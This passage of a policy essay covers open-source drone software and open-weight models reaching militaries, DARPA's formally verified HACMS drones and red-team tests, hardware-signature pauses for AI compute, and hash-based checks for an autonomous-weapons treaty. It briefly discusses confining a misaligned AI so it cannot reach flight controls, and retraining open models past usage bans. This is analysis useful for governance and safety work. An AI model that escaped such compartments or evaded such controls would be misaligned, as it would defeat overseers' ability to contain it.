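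Ukrainian sources say the drones struck more than 40 aircraft, or 34 per cent of the fleet that launches Russia's strategic cruise missiles. CSIS gives a price of $600 to $1,000 per drone, so all 117 cost at most $117,000. That total excludes the trucks, the explosives and 18 months of planning. A single A-50 radar aircraft costs about $350 million, and Russia has fewer than ten. AI probably helped the pilots aim at weak points such as fuel tanks, but nobody has publicly confirmed that any drone completed an attack by itself.

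404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* quotes Chris Anderson, one of ArduPilot's creators, who wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy."

ArduPilot's developers had tried to keep their software out of weapons. In their code of conduct (ArduPilot, 2018), they pledge not to knowingly support or facilitate the arming of vehicles that run it. Members of the team may not modify the code for weapons, or knowingly design, test or use an armed vehicle that runs it, even in their own time. ArduPilot's guidelines for AI coding assistants also prohibit generating code that supports weaponization.

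These rules bind ArduPilot's developers, but its licence lets anyone run the program for any purpose. On the project's forum, in a thread called *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases?*, a user complained about seeing ArduPilot tools on military drones in the Middle East. A developer replied that this was regrettable but that the team could do little except refuse to support or advertise such uses. Unitree could at least have questioned a suspicious order for its robots, but ArduPilot's developers don't have that chance because people can download the software without ordering it.

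A decentralist could reasonably welcome the attack, because Ukraine damaged bombers that had been firing missiles at its cities, using free software that required no foreign government's permission. But an autopilot does not favour defence in the way an air filter does. Russian forces can download ArduPilot too, and it would work equally well for flying a drone towards a power station.

### Llama and DeepSeek in Chinese military documents

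Some companies release AI models in a similar way. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these open-weight models and run the models or train them further on their own computers. The company cannot see what users do with a model or take it back.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers, some from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, described a military chatbot called ChatBIT. Pomfret and Pang (2024), in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, reported that the researchers had built it on Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, and trained it further on 100,000 records of military dialogue so that it could process intelligence and answer questions. The researchers hoped to extend it later to planning and command decisions.

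Meta's terms forbid military use, and the company said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised, but it had few ways to enforce those terms. In *d/acc*, Buterin uses "speed-bump" to describe the need to retrain an open model before it will do something forbidden, and ChatBIT suggests that this obstacle is small. It is less clear what the researchers gained. They did not say whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, doubted that so little data could have added much.

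There is more evidence about DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) found dozens of military procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools based on its models. These were a tiny share of the notices on the platform, which carries about 25,000 a day. Reuters reporters examined hundreds of papers, patents and tenders for an article that TechCentral republished in October 2025. They found a dozen tenders indicating the use of DeepSeek, and two dozen tenders and patents for drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help.

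*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 analysis by McFaul and Bresnick, describes a Chinese unit's request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a cluster of unmanned vehicles. This is the request closest to a weapons fleet, and the software is roughly the kind the Pentagon failed to obtain for Replicator.

A request does not show that a working system exists, however. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) studied more than 9,000 Chinese military requests related to AI from 2023 and 2024. Most of those they examined had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests experiments, and none was for a major weapon. The firmest judgement, from the security threat analysis company Recorded Future (2025), is that the Chinese military very likely uses both foreign and domestic models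 for intelligence tasks, a kind of office work.

Some Chinese military authors cited by Cheung and Lau warn that DeepSeek's large R1 model is too big for small drones and that a more compact one sometimes assigns targets too aggressively. Others fear that an enemy could study the open parts of the system to find ways of manipulating it. Openness makes it cheaper for an army to get started, but it also gives opponents a copy on which to test their attacks.

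### What a free download does to a refusal

The Chinese army might have gained access to DeepSeek's models even if the company had not published them. DeepSeek is subject to Chinese law, and the US State Department told Reuters that the company has willingly supported China's military. Llama is a better test of whether publication makes a difference, because Meta had prohibited military use and the researchers used its model anyway.

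Suppose the military in the invented example of five suppliers can also download a free, open model that is good enough for the job. The military would then always have a model, however reluctant the five companies are. If they all refused, it would still have to use the open model instead of theirs, and the difference in quality could be large for difficult tasks such as coordinating a swarm and small for translating documents.

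Buterin wants rival powers to keep pace with one another, so he thinks hostility to open models is becoming more dangerous. In his July 2025 essay he adds that openness alone does not make faster progress at the frontier good. If open models help China's army keep up with America's, neither may be able to dominate the other, but both will still have drones, probably running better software.

### The helicopter that hackers could not take over

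The best demonstration that computer security can keep intruders out of a fleet's controls comes from the Pentagon. In the 2010s its research agency, DARPA, ran a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) to test whether mathematics could protect vehicles from hackers. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its design and results.

The HACMS researchers used formal methods, which are ways of proving that a program does what its specification requires. Testers can try only some of the inputs a program might receive, but a proof can cover all of them if its assumptions are true. The researchers assumed that the hardware worked correctly, and that attackers knew the whole design and had read all the source code but could not physically touch the vehicle.

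The first test vehicle was an ArduCopter, a hobby drone from the ArduPilot family. A red team of professional hackers had six weeks to study it. They then connected to the drone in flight, commanded it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and flew the drone themselves.

Over the next 16 months the researchers replaced most of the software, writing about 80,000 lines with the new methods. They proved three things about the result:

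- The software was free of a large class of memory errors that hackers commonly exploit.
- The drone would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials.
- Any valid message that reached the drone would eventually reach its motor controller.

The red team tried for another six weeks and could not get in. (It could presumably still have jammed the radio, because no proof about software can guarantee that a message arrives.)

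The second vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly with or without pilots. Replacing all its software was impractical, so the researchers divided it into compartments. They kept the compartments separate with seL4, a small operating system core that an Australian team had already proved correct. They put flight controls and communications in one compartment and an unverified camera system in another.

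The red team then received complete control of the camera compartment. They could wreck the camera software but could not break out of the compartment or disturb the flight controls. DARPA's *HACMS* reports that the agency repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots on board. The red team failed again, and the pilots noticed no difference in how the aircraft flew.

In the last phase, the researchers added a geofence, verified software that overrides other commands to keep the vehicle inside a permitted area. It worked even when a disloyal maintenance worker loaded malicious software or a camera arrived from the factory infected.

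This is strong evidence, but proving software correct takes a lot of work, and a proof covers only what people choose to prove. seL4 has about 10,000 lines of code, and its proof has 480,000 lines and took 11 person-years. Proofs can also rest on false assumptions. Testers found bugs in CompCert, a compiler with a proof of correctness. The proof did not cover one part of the program and relied on a faulty model of the hardware. AI systems that write proofs should greatly reduce the work.

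### Safer from intruders and more obedient

The American armed forces have been slow to adopt these methods. The US Army paper *Correct by Construction for LSCOA* (Mills, Kapadia and Price, 2025), written by officers and advisers working with DARPA, calls the successes "disparate, small-scale and largely unharnessed by the services". The Army was considering applying the methods to a whole line of equipment, with the Air Force and Navy also taking part.

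If the Pentagon did this for its drones, outsiders would find it considerably harder to take control of them. A foreign hacker or a plotter without credentials would face the same barrier as the red team. The compartments could also help against a misaligned AI system. An AI that only recognises objects in camera images could be confined to the same compartment as the red team, unable to reach the flight controls whatever its goals.

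That protection disappears if commanders put the AI in charge of planning missions, because the AI would then hold valid credentials and the verified software would carry out its instructions. Formal methods also cannot yet prove that a large neural network will choose the right target, and Mills and colleagues list such networks among the new vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit.

The same proofs do not restrain a lawful commander. In a later Army test on a light vehicle, a hacker who got inside could not make it do anything its operator had not approved, but the operator's own commands still worked. The last of the three things that the HACMS researchers proved about their quadcopter is that it must act on every valid order it receives, which amounts to a guarantee of obedience. In the earlier example of the rebellious city, nobody could hijack the attacking drones, including any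 officers who wanted to stop the attack but had lost their credentials.

The geofence is a partial answer because it could enforce a rule that armed drones may not enter the country's own cities without approval from more than one institution. Verified software would make that rule much harder to remove secretly, even for a maintenance crew loyal to the president. Formal methods could do most to restrain a fleet here, since they can protect a limit on the owner just as well as they protect the owner's orders. HACMS shows that the engineering is possible, but the owner, or a legislature with power over the owner, still has to ask for the limit.

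Anyone can also download the code for the HACMS quadcopter, which the researchers published under an open licence. A small country could use it to protect rescue drones from hackers, and a foreign army could use it to protect its weapons in the same way.

### Three signatures a week

Verification means giving outsiders good reason to believe that a government is keeping a promise. Buterin's proposal in *d/acc* concerns the computers behind advanced AI. If AI systems close to superintelligence begin doing things that risk a catastrophe, he wants the world to be able to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time to prepare defences.

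Manufacturers would build a secure chip into industrial AI hardware, such as that used in data centres, but not into consumer devices. The hardware would stop running unless the chip received a new digital signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties.

Because the signatures would not name particular machines, a signature that kept one data centre running would work for every other, so the three bodies could not quietly exempt an army while stopping everyone else. To make this harder to evade, the hardware could require cryptographic proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. Buterin thinks a legal order to shut down would be weaker, because governments could add exemptions one by one.

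The rule that all three must sign makes stopping easy, perhaps too easy for a military user. Suppose each body has a one in a thousand chance of missing any given week, through a cyberattack, a strike or a legal dispute. The three bodies together issue 156 signatures a year, so the chance of at least one accidental stop in a year is:

1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 0.14

No commander would willingly depend on a targeting system with those odds. The bodies could allow a few days' grace, but three foreign or international offices could still each switch off part of the command system during a war, which is the more serious objection. Decentralists might object too, because the arrangement gives each body a veto over much of the world's computing. Whoever captured one of the bodies could threaten a shutdown to extract concessions.

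A pause would also affect only part of a fleet. It would halt the training of new models and any command software that runs in large data centres. Small drones use much simpler chips, which the scheme would probably not cover, so they could keep attacking during the pause.

### Chips made at home

The pause could work only if governments ordered chip factories to add the secure component, the three bodies agreed when to stop signing, and armed forces bought only the controlled hardware and admitted random inspectors. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Buterin's design makes it difficult to grant a military exemption after the chips leave the factory, but it does much less to prevent a government from ordering a separate batch without the secure component.

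China could do this with chips that American law does not reach. Shanxi 100 Trust, a military contractor, builds its AI computers mainly around processors from the Chinese company Huawei. Cheung and Lau found that the contractor had won defence contracts worth tens of millions of yuan. Many of the tenders that McFaul and Bresnick reviewed required domestic technology.

The switch from Nvidia to Huawei chips is incomplete. Reuters reporters counted 35 patent applications over two years from Chinese military-linked universities that mentioned Nvidia's A100 chip, and 15 that mentioned Huawei's Ascend. In May 2025 a Chinese military laboratory was still asking for 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which American export rules forbid it to buy. So a signature requirement on American designs alone would inconvenience the Chinese army for a while and give it another reason to buy from Huawei.

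Buterin's target of pausing 90 to 99 per cent of the world's AI hardware would let some of it keep running. That makes sense against a rogue AI that needs enormous computing power, but it is less reassuring if armies own the hardware that keeps running. A pause could stop 95 per cent of the world's AI hardware and still leave two large militaries with all of theirs.

Recent work on verification deals with the more basic task of locating chips. *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), from Georgetown's CSET, says that large-scale smuggling is undermining American export controls and discusses location verification as part of the response. Knowing a chip's location would help inspectors decide which buildings to visit, but it would not reveal what the chip was computing. A government would also have to cooperate before its own factories added location verification to their chips.

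In his July essay, Buterin argues that this work overlaps with defence, because hardware that people can check for hidden tampering is useful both for protecting a power station and for enforcing a treaty. He mentions IRIS, a project that tries to make chips easier to inspect. Such hardware would fill a gap in HACMS, which was built on the assumption that its chips were sound. Buterin admits that the pause is temporary, since a task that needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop in five years.

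### A sealed record of each attack

A different proposal deals with the weapons directly. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (Gubrud and Altmann, 2013) starts from a treaty that would allow remotely controlled weapons but require a human to select each target and decide on each attack. Gubrud and Altmann belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of experts who want limits on military robots.

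Such a treaty is hard to check because a software change can make a remotely controlled drone autonomous. Even if an army let inspectors read the code, it could load a different version after they left. An American government commission on AI therefore called arms control for these weapons "currently technically unverifiable" (quoted in Altmann, 2024, *Verification Is Possible*).

The two physicists' solution is to check after the attack. Their scheme, with Altmann's later additions, works like this:

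1. During an attack, the control station records what the operator sees, the commands, a video of the operator's hands, and who the operator and commander are. The state keeps the recording.
2. A "glass box" at the station stores a hash of the recording and the time of the command. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing a single bit of the file gives a different code, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the code.
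3. The station sends the code to a second glass box on the weapon, which also stores the time at which the weapon fires.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly collect the codes from both boxes. They learn nothing about tactics, because the codes look like gibberish.
5. Months later, the organisation picks some attacks, either at random or because they look suspicious, and asks for the recordings. It computes each hash again and compares it with the stored code. It also checks that the command came before the shot.

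The glass boxes are so called because their hardware and software are public, so every country can check that they do nothing else. Unlike ArduPilot's open design, this one gives an army little military advantage, and it gives the army's rivals a reason to trust the codes. The scheme also resembles the cryptographic tools that Buterin favours, because it lets a government prove something about its conduct without revealing most of the details.

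Inspectors could check a random sample of recordings instead of examining every attack. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 attacks and lets the machine decide in 20 of them. If inspectors request 50 recordings chosen at random, they have about a 65 per cent chance of selecting at least one of the 20. With 100 recordings, the chance rises to about 88 per cent. This assumes that they can recognise a violation from the recording.

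### What the codes cannot prove

A matching hash proves that nobody changed the recording afterwards, but the recording could have been misleading from the start. An operator might press a button each time a machine picked a target, without looking at the evidence. Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge the target without relying on the machine's assessment. Inspectors watching a video of someone's hands would struggle to tell whether the commander had used that information.

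Jamming raises a more practical problem. The weapon's glass box is supposed to show that the weapon was in contact with its operator at the time of the attack, but armed forces want autonomy largely because the enemy cuts that contact. A one-way attack drone would also destroy its own glass box when it explodes, so Altmann proposes that it send its data to the control station just before it strikes, which is when a jammer is most likely to block it. A treaty could forbid attacks without a working link, but armies that expect heavy jamming would then give up an ability they badly want.

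A state that makes its own drones could also build some without glass boxes. Chip controls would not prevent this, because a drone can run on ordinary processors. To expose a hidden fleet, Gubrud and Altmann's *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* adds routine inspections of the places where armed forces develop, make and store such weapons, along with each country's own intelligence. Gubrud and Altmann argue that large-scale development and testing would be hard to hide. In battle, reactions too fast for a person, or more separate groups of drones than the known operators could control, would also be suspicious. These checks might expose a fleet of thousands but probably not a few hundred drones meant for a coup.

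The scheme can record a government's lawful misuse of its fleet but can't prevent it. If a president orders an attack on protesters and a soldier selects each of them, the recordings will pass every check. They will also identify the soldier and the commander, and nobody can alter them without breaking the match. A later court would value that evidence, and some operators might refuse the order if they knew the record would outlast the president.

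A country could adopt this part without waiting for a treaty. The Senate committee's June draft would require records of how each autonomous weapon selected its targets. If the law also made the Pentagon send hashes of those records to a court or to Congress's own auditors, officials could not rewrite them undetected after a mistaken strike. This would need the consent of Congress and the president, but not of Beijing. The Chinese Communist Party could order something similar for its own forces, but China has no independent court or legislature to hold the hashes.

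### A check on one fielded system

A treaty version needs much wider consent. Each member would have to register its armed drones, fit them with the boxes, admit inspectors and hand over recordings when asked. For the United States to join, the Senate would have to approve the treaty by a two-thirds majority. In 1999 the Senate rejected the treaty banning nuclear tests, partly over doubts about verification, and the United States has still not ratified it, although the National Academies later published two studies of the technical questions. Better technology can remove sincere doubts about cheating, but, as Altmann acknowledges, opponents can also use such doubts as a pretext.

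He considers political will the main obstacle, since armies already record their remote attacks and the extra equipment would cost little compared with the weapons. States have accepted foreign inspectors before. European states allowed inspections of tanks and other heavy weapons under a now-defunct treaty on conventional forces, and an international organisation still inspects chemical plants. But inspecting remote attacks would be harder than counting tanks, because inspectors would have to judge what an operator knew at the moment of an attack.

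In 2024, 11 years after the first version, Altmann was still calling for engineers to build the boxes and test them in simulations, and for a systematic study of ways to cheat. He also suggests a smaller first step before any treaty, in which a trusted intermediary could hold the hashes for a willing army and later confirm that a recording was genuine. The army could then refute false accusations.

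The disagreement would be much closer to settled if one military accepted such checks on a drone it already uses. Outsiders would have to choose which attacks to examine, hold the codes and publish the results, including any failures. If the military kept accepting the checks after an embarrassing result, decentralists would have good evidence that verifiable technology can bind a state. If armies keep adopting verified software for their own protection while refusing outside checks, the sceptics will look right. The record so far favours the sceptics, since the Pentagon has put HACMS software on real vehicles and the glass box is still a proposal.

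The easiest volunteer to imagine is a small state that wants to reassure its neighbours. Its experience would show whether the method still works under jamming and attempts to cheat. The United States and China would have far more to hide, and each would want to know that the other had no second fleet without boxes.
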